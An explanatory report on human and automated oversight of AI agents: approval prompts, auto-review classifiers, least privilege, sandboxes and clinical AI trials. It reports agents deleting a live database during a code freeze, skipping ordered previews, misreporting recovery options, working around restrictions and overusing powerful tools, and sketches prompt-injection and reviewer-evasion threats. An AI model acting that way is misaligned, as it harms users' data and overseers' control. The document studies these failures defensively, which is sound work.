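Nearly everything an agent asks to do is harmless, so even a good reviewer that doesn't get tired will approve nearly every request. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, report that the automatic reviewer in OpenAI's Codex approves about 99% of the requests it sees, a higher share than Claude Code's users approve. The same reviewer refused 90.3% of a set of invented cases in which an agent went dangerously beyond its task.

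A planted error avoids this problem, because the experimenter knows the right answer and can count how many people give it.

### The dangerous command

Anthropic ran a test of this kind through a research vendor, with 1,053 paid testers who used the agent in an environment set up for the study. They knew that somebody was evaluating them but not what for. Partway through each session, the text of one prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. (Approving it did nothing harmful.)

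Of the 1,053 testers asked to approve a dangerous command, 143 (13.6%) refused. Auto mode blocked 937 (89%) of the same commands. Testers who met the dangerous command early in a session refused it about 17% of the time, compared with about 5% for those who had already answered 50 or more prompts.

A rate of 5% is close to what random refusals would produce, since ordinary Claude Code users refuse 3% of all prompts. Anthropic did not report how many harmless prompts the testers refused, so the results don't show whether the late group could tell dangerous commands from safe ones at all.

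The published counts also show that combining the two kinds of reviewer would have added little. Auto mode missed 116 commands, and people stopped 6 of those, so requiring a person's approval as well as the classifier's would have raised the catch rate only from 89% to 89.6%. People caught about 15% of the commands that the classifier caught and 5% of those it missed, so the missed commands seem to have been hard for people too.

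There are good reasons to doubt that the 13.6% figure applies to developers at work. The testers were not protecting their own code, and they may have assumed, correctly, that a vendor's test machine held nothing of value. A developer who could lose a week's work has more reason to read the prompts. The fall from 17% to 5% is also uncertain. Each tester saw only one planted command, so the two figures come from different people, and those who got through 50 prompts may have been quicker to click from the start.

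On the other hand, people tend to take more care when they know somebody is evaluating them, and the planted command was meant to be obvious. Even if developers caught four times as many dangerous commands in their own projects as the testers did, they would still stop only 54%.

The classifier's 89% should be treated with as much caution, because it depends on which commands the company chose to plant. When Anthropic collected 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond what a user wanted, an earlier version of the classifier missed 17% of them, usually because it detected the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had agreed to. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested auto mode in the spring on deliberately ambiguous tasks, which are harder than ordinary use, and found that it missed 81% of the actions that went too far.

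### Harm in flagged sessions

Anthropic also looked for harm in real use. It had a model grade sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, rating how much damage the agent did and whether the user had asked for it. Serious harm meant damage on the scale of deleting rows from a live database. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of flagged sessions in auto mode.

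These percentages describe only flagged sessions. The rate across all sessions depends on how often each kind is flagged, which Anthropic did not publish. If, hypothetically, the safety systems flagged 10 of every 1,000 manual sessions and 30 of every 1,000 automatic ones, serious harm would occur in 0.63 of every 1,000 manual sessions and 0.72 of every 1,000 automatic ones, making manual approval slightly safer.

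Users also chose their own mode. Anthropic recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems by hand, so developers who followed this advice would have put their most dangerous work in the manual group, which alone could produce a gap. Even in manual mode, a person may not have seen the harmful command. By June, almost half of the active command-line users had written a standing rule that let some shell commands run without approval, and many of these rules were broad enough to cover any Python program.

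The flagged sessions are therefore much weaker evidence than the planted command. They fit the claim that manual approval prevents less harm than auto mode, but fit other explanations about as well. A convincing test would randomly assign developers to a mode, let them work on their own projects, and count serious harm across every session.

### The change of default

Anthropic introduced auto mode as an optional preview, and its *Auto mode for Claude Code* recommended using the mode in isolated environments. On 14 August 2026, auto mode became the default for new sessions on individual and team plans, unless the user or an administrator had already chosen another setting. The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) records that a later version extended the default to every plan, and in October Anthropic announced the same default for most of its other Claude apps.

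Cursor, which sells a coding tool that works with many companies' models, also uses automatic review, now the default for new users. Gomes and McPeak explain in *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review* that people stop reading prompts carefully after seeing enough of them. Cursor's classifier blocks about 4% of the actions it reviews, and users are interrupted at least once in about 7% of conversations.

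All three companies profit when their agents run longer with fewer stops, and Anthropic reports in the same article that teams and businesses that adopted auto mode complete about 25% more code changes. This financial interest is a reason to check the companies' evidence, but not to dismiss it. Willison (2026), in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, a blog post about Anthropic's article of that name, accepts that constant approval requests don't produce safe behaviour. But he points out that auto mode still let through 11% of the dangerous commands, and he wants more independent confirmation that it resists malicious instructions hidden in web pages and files.

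Of 1,000 dangerous commands, reviewers like the paid testers would let 864 through, and the classifier would let through 110. An agent in auto mode would therefore have to attempt nearly eight times as many dangerous commands to do as much damage as one with a person clicking "approve", so a 25% increase in work would not come close to cancelling the benefit. The classifier would do worse than a developer who really reads each command and catches 95% of the dangerous ones. When Anthropic described the first version, it said it did not consider it a replacement for careful human review of high-stakes systems.

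Neither kind of reviewer protects much against an agent with aims of its own. Trębacz and colleagues warn that a model hiding its intentions could write a request that looks harmless, or do damage inside the sandbox, where the automatic reviewer doesn't check actions.

The new default also tests premise C for an organisation that chose an agent because it asks before acting. The product keeps its name and tools, but a person no longer approves each step unless somebody changes the setting back. Administrators can set one mode for everyone, but they may not notice that they need to.

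### What independent studies found

No independent study seems to have repeated the test with the dangerous command, but several have examined parts of the same problem. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 107 software practitioners about how they handle permission requests. Of these, 47.7% said they read the requests carefully, 33.6% said they skim them, and 20.6% said they approve them by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee complained that close reading "defeats the point of being faster".

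People tend to overstate their own diligence, as the nurses who denied using workarounds did. Still, the answers suggest that attention is selective rather than absent. About three-quarters of respondents said they look more closely at requests to write or delete something or to gain wider privileges.

Developers who review an agent's code carefully don't seem to be much more careful than others about approving its actions. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code an agent wrote, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the other developers, a difference that could easily be chance. Reviewing the code afterwards can't replace reviewing the actions, because a command can expose a password or delete a database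 without leaving any trace in the code.

Developers who were aware of security or privacy problems with agents were also more likely to approve actions without close review (70%) than those who weren't (43%). Heavy use might explain this, since heavy users may hear of more problems and see more prompts, but the difference remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how long and how often people had used agents. Developers of safety-critical systems also reported less scrutiny than others for six of the seven types of action. If these self-reports are accurate, a hospital can't rely on risk training or the seriousness of the work to keep people reading the prompts carefully.

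*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in Singapore that planted errors in an agent's finished code instead of its commands. Thirty-six programmers each completed six short tasks with a coding agent. In two of the tasks, the code contained a defect that the automatic checks didn't reveal. The instructions had warned that those checks covered only basic functions. Participants fixed 28 of 71 such defects, or 39%. In 34 of the 43 cases where they failed, they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5, so their confidence was a poor guide to whether they had missed a defect.

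The same experiment offers weak evidence that planted errors can train reviewers as well as measure them. After three tasks, participants saw how their solutions had done. They fixed 28% of the hidden defects before this feedback and 51% after it. Practice may explain some of the improvement, since there was no group without feedback. Vigilance also seemed to fade quickly. Participants fixed half of the hidden defects that came directly after a task with a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a faultless task came in between.

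### Plans and single steps

The users who approved 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts rejected 39% of the plans it presented. A plan describes in ordinary language what the agent intends to do, usually before it changes anything. The contrast suggests that people are still willing to supervise, and that they engage when asked a question they can answer.

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 sessions and estimated that people made about 70% of the decisions about what to do but only 20% of those about how to do it. For example, a developer who asked for a faster search page has a view on whether to redesign the database but may have none on the fortieth command that the redesign requires.

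But a high rejection rate is no better evidence that plan review prevents harm than a high approval rate. Developers reject plans because they prefer another approach or forgot to mention something, which has little to do with danger. To learn whether plan review prevents harm, someone would have to plant a dangerous step in a plan and count how many people object. The companies and researchers discussed here have not published such a test.

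Many dangerous actions would also be missing from the plan. In one incident inside Anthropic, an agent failed to upload a report to an internal drive and then tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site. The plan could only have mentioned the upload, because the agent turned to the public site after the upload failed. In another incident, a user asked an agent to cancel a job, and the agent picked the one with the most similar name, which could have belonged to someone else. A person who reviewed only the plans would have seen nothing wrong and approved both tasks.

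### Too many prompts, or a weak safeguard

The evidence supports two interpretations. Step-by-step approval may fail as a limit because people will not reliably judge a stream of technical requests, or it may be able to work, but developers make agents ask for it too often and about the wrong things.

OpenAI's data show that manual approval would create many unnecessary prompts. In a snapshot of 10,000 agent actions inside the company, 9,280 stayed within the sandbox and needed no approval. Under manual approval, each of the remaining 720 would have interrupted a person. The automatic reviewer refused 7 of them, and the agent found another way in 4 of those cases, which left 3 questions for a human. A person might read all 3, but would have little reason to keep reading through 720 prompts to stop 7 actions.

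Some users get so many permission prompts that they turn them off. In the study of 290 reports of damaged files, 80 involved users who had let the agent act without asking. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions started with permission checks switched off. The prompts gave these users no protection, so a classifier that misses one dangerous command in nine is a large improvement for them.

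The number of approval requests doesn't seem to be the main problem, because Anthropic's testers missed about 83% of the dangerous commands even at the start of a session. Fatigue might explain why the share they caught fell from 17% to 5%, but it can't explain most of the misses.

Yan's experiment comes closer to separating the effect of the number of prompts from the effect of their wording. In it, 113 people from outside the software industry supervised a simulated assistant through a day of email, travel and errands. Seven of the assistant's 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading private messages or publicly announcing that the user was travelling. Each prompt described the action in plain language.

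People who had to approve all 18 actions blocked 59.6% of the overreaching ones. That is more than four times the rate among testers who saw technical commands, but the tasks and participants differ too much to attribute the difference to wording alone. In a second group, a model handled 8 of the 11 legitimate actions, leaving people with 10 prompts that included all 7 overreaching actions. They blocked 53.9% of the overreaching actions, so reducing the number of prompts brought no visible improvement. Both groups saw few prompts, so the experiment can't show what happens when the number falls from hundreds to ten.

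A third group set standing rules of "allow", "ask" or "never" for four kinds of action, such as spending money or deleting things. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules. They then approved two-thirds of the overreach that the assistant asked them about, and blocked about 20 percentage points less overreach than the people who had to approve each action individually. Rules made in advance helped only where people chose "never", which they did 16 times.

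People may have welcomed some of this overreach, and they are entitled to accept help they didn't ask for. When the assistant offered to call the airport to confirm the flight, 88% of those asked to approve every action said yes. The experiment therefore probably understates how well people can stop actions they don't want. It was also a simulation, with no real money or messages at stake.

These results favour the second reading of what is wrong with today's prompts, but they don't suggest that better prompts would be enough. People seem to scrutinise clear questions about consequences more closely than technical commands. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, developers who inspect the exact changes before accepting code also reported reviewing several risky types of action more closely, perhaps because they have something concrete to check. But even in Yan's favourable conditions, people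 let through about 40% of the actions that nobody had requested.

Watching the agent instead of approving its steps has a similar weakness. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) describes four ways developers supervise agents: setting limits beforehand, planning with the agent, monitoring it as it works, and reviewing the result. Monitoring and reviewing still require a person to spot the problem. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), participants who read an agent's step-by-step record missed small errors with large effects.

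An agent that asks less often also depends more on the software that decides when to ask. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 65% of developers wanted the agent to check in before it changed critical, live or security-sensitive code, and 57% wanted it to pause when their instructions were ambiguous. These are sensible times to ask, but the software has to recognise them. If it mistakes a live database for a test copy, it won't ask the person for permission.

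If the hospital let its assistant order blood tests once a doctor clicked to approve them, it could apply these results before relying on that approval. The prompt could include the patient, the test and the reason for it, in terms the doctor can check against the visit. The hospital could reserve prompts for orders that matter. It could also plant an occasional wrong order, which the system would cancel automatically, to measure what share of them doctors stop. If they stopped 60%, approval would be a useful second check, but the hospital would still need another way to prevent wrong orders where a mistake would be unacceptable.

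## Technical limits on what a system can reach and do

A busy doctor may click "approve" on a wrong order without reading it. If the hospital's AI assistant has no login for the ordering system, it can't put a wrong order in front of her. Premise E, that the system cannot act beyond what the organisation has granted it, is attractive because such a limit works equally well however busy the staff are. But an organisation can easily mistake instructions about what the system must not do for a limit of this kind.

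### The Replit incident

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, a software entrepreneur, was building an application with an AI agent from Replit, whose online platform lets people create software by describing it. He had declared a code freeze, which meant the agent should change nothing, but it deleted the application's live database. According to SFist (2025), Lemkin had also told the agent to "always show all proposed changes before implementing", and it had not done so.

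The agent later wrote that it had "panicked". This is weak evidence about the cause, because a language model can write a plausible account of a mistake without any record of what caused it.

Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable. Fortune (2025) reported that the company began separating development databases from live ones automatically, improved its system for restoring earlier versions, and started work on a "planning-only" mode, in which users can discuss changes with the agent without risking live code. Tom's Hardware quotes Masad as saying the separation would prevent such deletions "categorically".

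Separate databases keep live data out of the agent's reach while it works on the application, which a better-worded instruction could not guarantee. A planning mode gives users a setting for the restriction that Lemkin had tried to impose by instructing the agent.

### Instructions and permissions

An instruction such as "do not change the database" is text that the model reads along with the rest of the conversation, and it makes some actions less likely. A permission is a rule that other software checks when the model tries to act. If an agent with a read-only login sends a command to delete a table, the database returns an error, whether the agent misunderstood the request, lost track of the instruction in a long conversation, or followed malicious text hidden in a file.

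The difference between telling an agent not to change a database and removing its permission to do so matters most when the agent acts often. Suppose an agent follows the instruction 999 times out of 1,000 and has 5,000 opportunities a year to damage the database. On average, it would do so five times a year. Without write permission, the expected number is zero, unless someone has set up the login incorrectly.

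In *When Lower Privileges Suffice*, Yang, Bu and colleagues (2026) tested which tools agents choose when they have more powerful ones than they need. They built 544 simulated tasks, each with three narrow tools and three more powerful ones. Any of these tools could do the job, but the narrow ones sometimes failed temporarily, for example with a connection error. Six of the 11 models used a needlessly powerful tool in more than 30% of cases, while the best stayed below 10%.

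Models chose needlessly powerful tools much more often after narrower ones failed. GPT-5.2 started with a powerful tool in only 5 cases, but it switched to one in 13 cases after trying one narrow tool and in 35 after trying two. Telling some smaller models to prefer narrow tools and to retry before moving to stronger ones helped, but less so once tools began to fail. On the healthcare tasks, the share of needless choices ranged from 1.5% for Claude 4.6 Sonnet to 64.6% for a small open model. Newer models have since replaced several of those tested and may be more restrained.

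The agents in this simulation had permission to use every tool, so none of them bypassed a limit. The results show what can happen when an organisation makes a powerful tool available to a model and relies on the model not to use it.

General safety training doesn't reliably stop models from using powerful tools needlessly. When Yang and colleagues trained models to refuse harmful requests, one model became far less willing to help with harmful tasks, but its needless use of powerful tools rose from 50.4% to 60.7%. Training aimed directly at restraint works better. Tu and Tu (2026), in *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents*, reduced a small model's errors of this kind from 4.56% to 0.79%. They still conclude that such training doesn't replace permission checks and sandboxes.

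Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) reports that the company's models sometimes worked around a restriction instead of stopping, though the cases Anthropic had found had minimal real-world impact. A hospital should therefore test whether a limit holds before relying on it. For example, a technician could log in with the assistant's account and try to order a blood test for an invented patient. This would be a much stronger check than asking the assistant whether it can order tests.

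### What each limit prevents

**Read-only access** prevents a system from changing or deleting data. With it, the hospital's assistant could look up a patient's medicines but not change a dose. Salerno and colleagues surveyed software practitioners, and 98.1% were more willing to grant read-only access than other kinds. Read-only access is less reassuring in a hospital, where disclosure is itself a harm. An assistant that can read every record could put one patient's HIV diagnosis in another patient's letter. In the same survey, 61.7% said they would never give an agent access to sensitive data, but an assistant that drafts medical notes needs such access.

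**Draft-only output** lets a system write only to a place where its work has no effect yet. GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, does this with its coding agent. The agent can save changes to its own copy of a project but can't put them directly into the main version. The hospital's pending tray works the same way.

**A short list of tools** leaves a system unable to take some actions at all. *Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive* (2026) treats the tools an agent can see as its standing authority, meaning power it holds whether or not the current task calls for it. A hospital assistant that drafts notes might need only three tools: one to fetch the transcript, one to read the patient's medicines, and one to save a draft. A single tool that could run any database query would replace the first two, but it could also read every other patient's records.

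*FORTIS* (2026), which tests how agents choose among such tools, suggests why the general tool is risky even when nobody is attacking the system. When a request covered several items, models tended to use a broad tool, even though they could have used a narrow one several times. If a doctor asked for summaries of her six afternoon patients, an assistant with both kinds of tool might export the whole clinic's records instead of opening those six.

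**A sandbox** limits what a program can connect to. The hospital could let the assistant connect only to the language model, the transcripts, the medication list and the pending tray. If a referral letter contained a hidden instruction to send records to an outside address, the sandbox would block the connection. The sandbox doesn't control what passes through the permitted connections, so a wrong dose could still reach the pending tray.

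**Separate test and live systems** keep experiments away from real data, as in Replit's remedy. Before each update, the hospital could test the new version of the assistant on a copy of its record system filled with invented patients. This protects real patients only if the copy has its own logins, because if a technician reuses a live password, an error in the test can still reach the real record.

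**Spending and rate caps** limit damage without assessing each action. Suppose a faulty update makes the assistant put the wrong patient's name on every draft, and staff notice after three hours. At 200 drafts an hour, they would have 600 to correct, but a cap of 20 an hour would reduce that to 60. An action can still be wrong even if it stays under the cap. *Beyond OAuth* (2026) gives the example of a user who sets a $500 limit and asks an agent to pay $100, where the limit would still let the agent pay $499.

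**Reversible actions** let people undo a mistake after they notice it. According to The Stack, restoring an earlier version on Replit's platform also restores the database. The hospital could keep every version of a draft, and it should store them where the assistant can't delete them. It could also hold outgoing letters for half an hour so that a doctor can recall them. A hospital can restore a deleted medication list, but it can't take back a dose that a patient has swallowed.

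These limits guard against different failures, so a hospital gets more protection from combining them than from choosing the strictest one. Read-only access does nothing about leaks, which a sandbox can reduce, and neither helps if the assistant floods the pending tray with bad drafts.

### Why access grows

Least privilege, the rule that a system gets only the access its task needs, is decades old and has few opponents, but following it takes work. For example, an administrator could create a login that lets a medical AI assistant read only today's transcript and the current patient's medicines. The administrator would have to test the login, and doctors would complain about each missing permission. Giving the assistant the same access as a doctor might take five minutes, and everything would work the first time.

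Sometimes a service doesn't offer a permission as narrow as the task requires. Many online services use a standard called OAuth, which lets a person give a program access to part of their account through permissions with names such as "files.read". According to *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026), a permission like this doesn't specify which documents the agent needs, what it needs them for, who may receive the contents, or that access should end when the task does. An administrator who wants to grant access to one folder for one afternoon may have to grant too much access or none at all.

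Agents often inherit the access rights of whoever starts them. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) gives the hypothetical example of a chief financial officer whose agent answers questions in a shared chat channel. The agent can read salary data because its user can, so it may reveal salaries to colleagues who have no right to see them. Similarly, if a medical consultant is allowed to open a patient's restricted psychiatric notes, an AI assistant running under her login might include details from them in a summary she requests for the clinic's booking staff.

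Permissions that look harmless one at a time can become dangerous together. If the assistant can read patients' records, read email from outside the hospital, and send email, an attacker could email the hospital a message with hidden instructions to look up a patient and send back the record. *MCP-38* (2026) catalogues threats to systems that use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting AI models to tools. It describes how an attacker who manipulates an agent gains the combined powers of all its tools.

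The number of tool combinations grows faster than the number of tools. Ten tools make 45 pairs, and an eleventh adds ten more. An administrator who approves tools one at a time may judge each one correctly without considering the pairs.

Access also tends to accumulate. According to *MCP-38*, new features come with requests for extra permissions, but nobody reduces the permissions when a feature is retired. The hospital might give its assistant access to the booking system for a three-month trial of automatic follow-up appointments, end the trial, and forget to remove the login. This is role creep in the system's permissions, and it can happen without any change to the drafting tool that doctors see.

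### Measurements of excess access

Most available measurements cover add-ons for agents, which researchers can download, rather than the private settings of companies and hospitals. *We Urgently Need Privilege Management in MCP* (2025) analysed 2,562 MCP plugins and found that functions for controlling the computer or using the network were widespread.

Agent skills are folders of written instructions, often with scripts, that an agent loads to do a particular kind of job. Pandey, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Maliciousness*, examined 6,309 skills from two online marketplaces. Half appeared able to run commands on the user's computer, 31% to write files, and 13% to reach passwords or other credentials. A skill directs the agent to use rights that the user's session already has, which may be extensive, but doesn't give it new ones.

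Skills have a field in which an author can list tools. In at least one major agent, listing a tool removes the approval prompts for it but leaves every other tool available, so the list does not restrict what the skill can use. Only 770 of the 6,061 skills with a readable header listed any tools, and 59% of those lists understated what the skill could do.

These figures measure how much power skills have, and some skills need that power. A skill that organises files, for example, has to be able to write them. Pandey and colleagues also left out the most and least popular skills, and relied largely on language models to infer what each skill could do, so the percentages don't describe the marketplaces as a whole.

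Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured excess more directly in *SkillScope*. They counted an action as over-privileged if the user's request didn't authorise it or if the task would have succeeded without it. They generated tasks for suspicious skills, ran them, and checked what happened when they removed the doubtful action. Of 68,312 skills, 6,590 (9.6%) did more than a task required. One skill, meant to chart the user's work sessions from records on the computer, also told the agent to collect the user's command history and send data to an outside account. The true share could be higher, because the method finds only behaviour that the generated tasks trigger.

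In public code, developers rarely write permission limits into the files that guide their agents. Madatha (2026), in *A Deterministic Control Plane for LLM Coding Agents*, examined 6,145 such files and found that fewer than 1% declared any. The share was 33% among files that control automated jobs on GitHub, often in the same projects. Madatha calls this result indicative because the program that searched for limits was fragile and found only 31 genuine examples. Some developers may also set limits elsewhere, such as in a sandbox.

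These studies don't show how much unnecessary access a typical hospital assistant has. A hospital can find out by comparing the permissions it has granted with a log of the ones the assistant has used. If the assistant has 12 permissions and has used 4 in the past 90 days, the other 8 are candidates for removal. Staff should first check whether any of the 8 has a rare but legitimate use, such as an annual report.

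### Software that refuses inputs outside its scope

Clinical software can also have a technical limit on the cases it accepts, which might help prevent misuse. *Understanding Clinicians' Informational Needs for AI-Driven Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Mingels, Piehl and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool called INFLUENCE, which estimates the risk that breast cancer will return in patients who have completed treatment intended to cure them. People used it to guide initial treatment, which led to inadequate recommendations. A version that required the treatment's end date would have been harder to misuse.

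Mingels and colleagues interviewed eight clinicians and eight AI experts in the Netherlands. The experts thought it would be safest to lock a tool's scope in the software, by restricting the inputs or blocking predictions for patients outside the intended group. The clinicians were divided, and some wanted to judge for themselves whether a tool applied. One pointed out that some people in their sixties function like people over 80, while some 72-year-olds are unusually fit for their age. A software lock that excluded patients over 70 would block predictions for the fit 72-year-old but allow them for a frail 65-year-old.

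Pop-up warnings were the main alternative, but clinicians doubted that colleagues would read or respect them. The choice is then between a warning that people may ignore and a lock that will sometimes be wrong. Sixteen interviews can't show which is better, and neither group was describing a lock it had tested.

A calculator is also easier to restrict to its intended use than a language model. It can reject an age of 39 if its range starts at 40. A doctor can ask the hospital's assistant about a dose in many ways, so the hospital would need another model to recognise dosing questions. That model would miss some and block some legitimate requests. It would be more reliable to remove the text box so that the assistant can only turn transcripts into drafts, but doctors could then no longer ask it to shorten a note.

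### A block on a dangerous drug pair

A trial of a near-absolute block on doctors' orders showed that such a limit can both work and cause harm. Patients who take the blood thinner warfarin with the antibiotic trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole are much more likely to bleed. In the trial, published in 2010, Brian Strom and colleagues at the University of Pennsylvania randomly assigned nearly 2,000 clinicians to either a new computer block on prescribing the two together or the existing practice, in which a pharmacist intervened.

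Penn Medicine, the university's health system, describes the block as a "nearly hard stop". The computer blocked the order unless the clinician certified, by a deliberately inconvenient method, that the patient needed both drugs. Among clinicians who met the block, 57.2% of alerts were not followed by a reorder of the drug within ten minutes, compared with 13.5% in the other group. The gap may overstate the benefit, since a pharmacist could have changed some clinicians' minds after the ten minutes.

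The university's review board stopped the trial after six months because four patients in the blocked group had received one of the drugs late. The delays lasted up to three days, according to International Business Times' *Automatic drug safety system can delay treatment*. None of the four was harmed, but some patients, including some with HIV, need both drugs. The board had at first rejected the trial because it thought the block was so obviously better that withholding it from half of the clinicians would be unethical.

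The block produced 194 alerts, and clinicians gave the desired response to 111 of them. At the other group's response rate, they would have done so for about 26. So the block changed roughly 85 orders, and it delayed treatment for four patients. These counts don't show whether it did more good than harm, because they don't show how many bleeds it prevented or whether the delays injured anyone. A hospital that introduces a block therefore needs to track the patients it delays as well as the orders it stops.

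The trial's warning applies more to limits that block the doctor than to limits that block only the assistant. Strom's block stopped the doctor from ordering the drug, so a patient who needed both drugs had to wait until somebody got past it. If the hospital denies its assistant a login for the ordering system, the doctor can still order the test herself, and the patient loses little. But if the hospital came to depend on the assistant for ordering, a refusal on a night with few staff could delay treatment in the same way.

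### Harm through advice

Restricting an AI assistant's access limits what it can do directly, but the assistant can still influence what a doctor does with her own access. If it suggests a wrong dose and she misses the error, keeping it out of the ordering system won't prevent the mistake, because she places the order herself.

The agent in the Replit incident made this kind of error when it told Lemkin, after deleting the database, that restoring it would not work. He tried anyway and recovered the data. If he had believed the agent, he might have given up on data that still existed. A read-only login or a sandbox would not have stopped the agent from giving him that advice.

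An assistant's advice can also lead people to loosen its limits. The assistant might truthfully tell a doctor that it could write better referral letters with access to patients' full records, and she might ask the administrator to grant it. Stix and colleagues worry about a future system that does this deliberately, but an honest and useful suggestion could have the same result. It helps if the person who grants access doesn't use the assistant and has to record which task needs the new permission.

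The hospital can place some checks after the doctor's decision. A block like Strom's applies to an order whether the idea came from her or from the assistant, and a pharmacy system can reject a dose ten times the usual maximum. But these checks only examine orders the doctor places. If the assistant's note attributes the patient's cough to his blood-pressure tablets and the doctor agrees, she never orders the chest X-ray.

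## Narrow tasks compared with low autonomy

Giving an AI system a narrow task might make it safer without limiting its autonomy, because narrow tasks are easier to test. A hospital could test a program that only looks for tumours on chest X-rays by running it on a few thousand X-rays from patients whose diagnosis doctors later confirmed. It couldn't test in advance whether an AI assistant gives good advice about every illness a patient might have. The X-ray test would work even if the program booked follow-up scans by itself. People who talk about a "supporting role" often don't distinguish between a narrow task and low autonomy.

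### Four combinations

| | Low autonomy | High autonomy |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow task | Software marks suspicious areas on a mammogram, and a radiologist decides whether to call the woman back | Software examines photographs of a diabetic patient's eyes and issues a referral that no doctor reviews |
| Broad task | A chatbot answers any medical question a doctor asks, but can't act | An agent reads the record, works out what the patient needs, and orders the tests |

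The two limits affect uncaught errors in different ways. Low autonomy gives somebody the chance to catch an error. Narrowness helps the hospital learn the error rate before it relies on the system, and stops that rate from changing with every new kind of question. The chatbot's error rate depends on what doctors ask it, even though it looks safe because it can only advise. The eye program has a measurable error rate, which has to be low because nobody checks its results.

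### Breast screening in Sweden

In European breast screening, two radiologists usually read each mammogram, and radiologists are in short supply. The Swedish MASAI trial (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence) tested whether AI could make some second readings unnecessary. Between April 2021 and December 2022, researchers randomly assigned nearly 106,000 women to AI-supported screening or to standard double reading.

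Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025), in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer*, describe how the AI-supported group worked:

1. The software gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10, calibrated so that about a tenth of mammograms received each score.
2. One radiologist read the mammograms with scores of 1 to 9, and two read those with a score of 10.
3. For scores of 8 and above, the software also marked suspicious areas. Radiologists could see the score from the start, but their instructions were to turn on the marks only after reading the images themselves.
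4. They were also to recall every woman in the riskiest 1%, unless the finding was an obvious false alarm.

With AI support, radiologists found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women (338 among 53,043), compared with 5.0 per 1,000 without it (262 among 52,872). The rate of false alarms was almost the same in both groups. Radiologists with AI support did 44% fewer readings, 61,248 compared with 109,692.

Dropping second readings might let dangerous cancers through, even if the method finds more cancers overall. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) therefore reports the trial's main outcome, the rate of interval cancers. Doctors diagnose these after a clear screening and before the next one is due, or within two years of a woman's final screening. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without, and Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer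 screening* gives the counts as 82 and 93. The difference of 11 could easily be due to chance, but the result makes an increase of more than about 18% unlikely, which is within the 20% limit the researchers had set beforehand. Screening with AI detected 80.5% of the cancers known by the end of follow-up, compared with 73.8% without it.

Screening found 76 more cancers in the AI-supported group, but that group had only 11 fewer interval cancers, so most of the extra cancers would probably not have caused symptoms within two years. Early treatment will have helped some of these women, while others may have been treated for a cancer that would never have harmed them. The trial didn't measure unnecessary treatment or deaths from breast cancer.

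The software had little autonomy in diagnosis, because a radiologist read every mammogram. But it had full autonomy in sorting the mammograms, and nobody approved its decision to give roughly nine in ten women one reader instead of two. MASAI is therefore partly evidence that a well-tested system can safely take over one small decision.

A narrow task doesn't by itself make people good reviewers. The radiologists misled by false suggestions in the experiment by Dratsch and colleagues were also reading mammograms. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes another experiment, in which ten British readers detected 71% of a set of cancers unaided but only 39% with an AI that had missed them. Hiding the marks during the first reading may have protected MASAI's radiologists, but the trial can't show whether it did, because no group saw the marks immediately.

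Lund University reports that many Swedish regions have started using AI-supported screening. The MASAI trial tested one AI product on one manufacturer's machines, and 14 of its 16 radiologists had more than five years' experience. A region with different equipment or newer staff would be wise to count its own interval cancers.

### A check behind the clinician in Kenya

Penda Health runs primary care clinics in and around Nairobi. Most of its patients see clinical officers, who have three years of academic training and a year's internship and treat everything from coughs to high blood pressure. Penda's tool, AI Consult, uses OpenAI's GPT-4o to check their decisions. It covers nearly all of medicine but can only advise.

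*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that checks a clinician's notes during a visit. In an earlier version, clinicians had to press a button to get feedback, and they did so in only about 60% of visits. The newer version runs whenever the clinician finishes a section of the record, such as the diagnosis or the medicines. The model reads what she has written so far and returns a colour, usually within a few seconds. Green means no concerns. Yellow appears as a bell that she can open or ignore. Red opens a warning that she must acknowledge before she continues, though she can leave her decision unchanged. In one case, a red warning led a clinician to remove an unnecessary antibiotic.

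From January to April 2025, Penda gave the tool to a randomly chosen half of the clinicians at each of 15 clinics. The study covered 39,849 visits. Independent physicians rated the records of 5,666 visits without knowing which clinicians had the tool. After a one-month introduction, clinicians with AI Consult made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than their colleagues. For every 18 visits, about one fewer had a diagnostic error, and for every 14 visits, about one fewer had a treatment error.

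The benefit depended on a lot of work by managers. During the first month, treatment errors were only 4% lower, which could have been chance. Clinicians who saw the red warnings initially left about as many problems unresolved as those in the comparison group, whose warnings the software recorded but did not show. Penda then coached clinicians, appointed enthusiasts at each clinic, and told individual clinicians how often they left warnings unresolved. The share of visits that ended with an unresolved red warning fell to 20% among clinicians who saw the warnings and stayed at 40% in the comparison group.

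Physicians also found treatment errors in about a third of the visits in which the tool's final verdict on treatment was green. Some of these may not have been errors, because two physicians who rated the same visit often disagreed. Treatment error is therefore a much less certain outcome than a biopsy-confirmed cancer.

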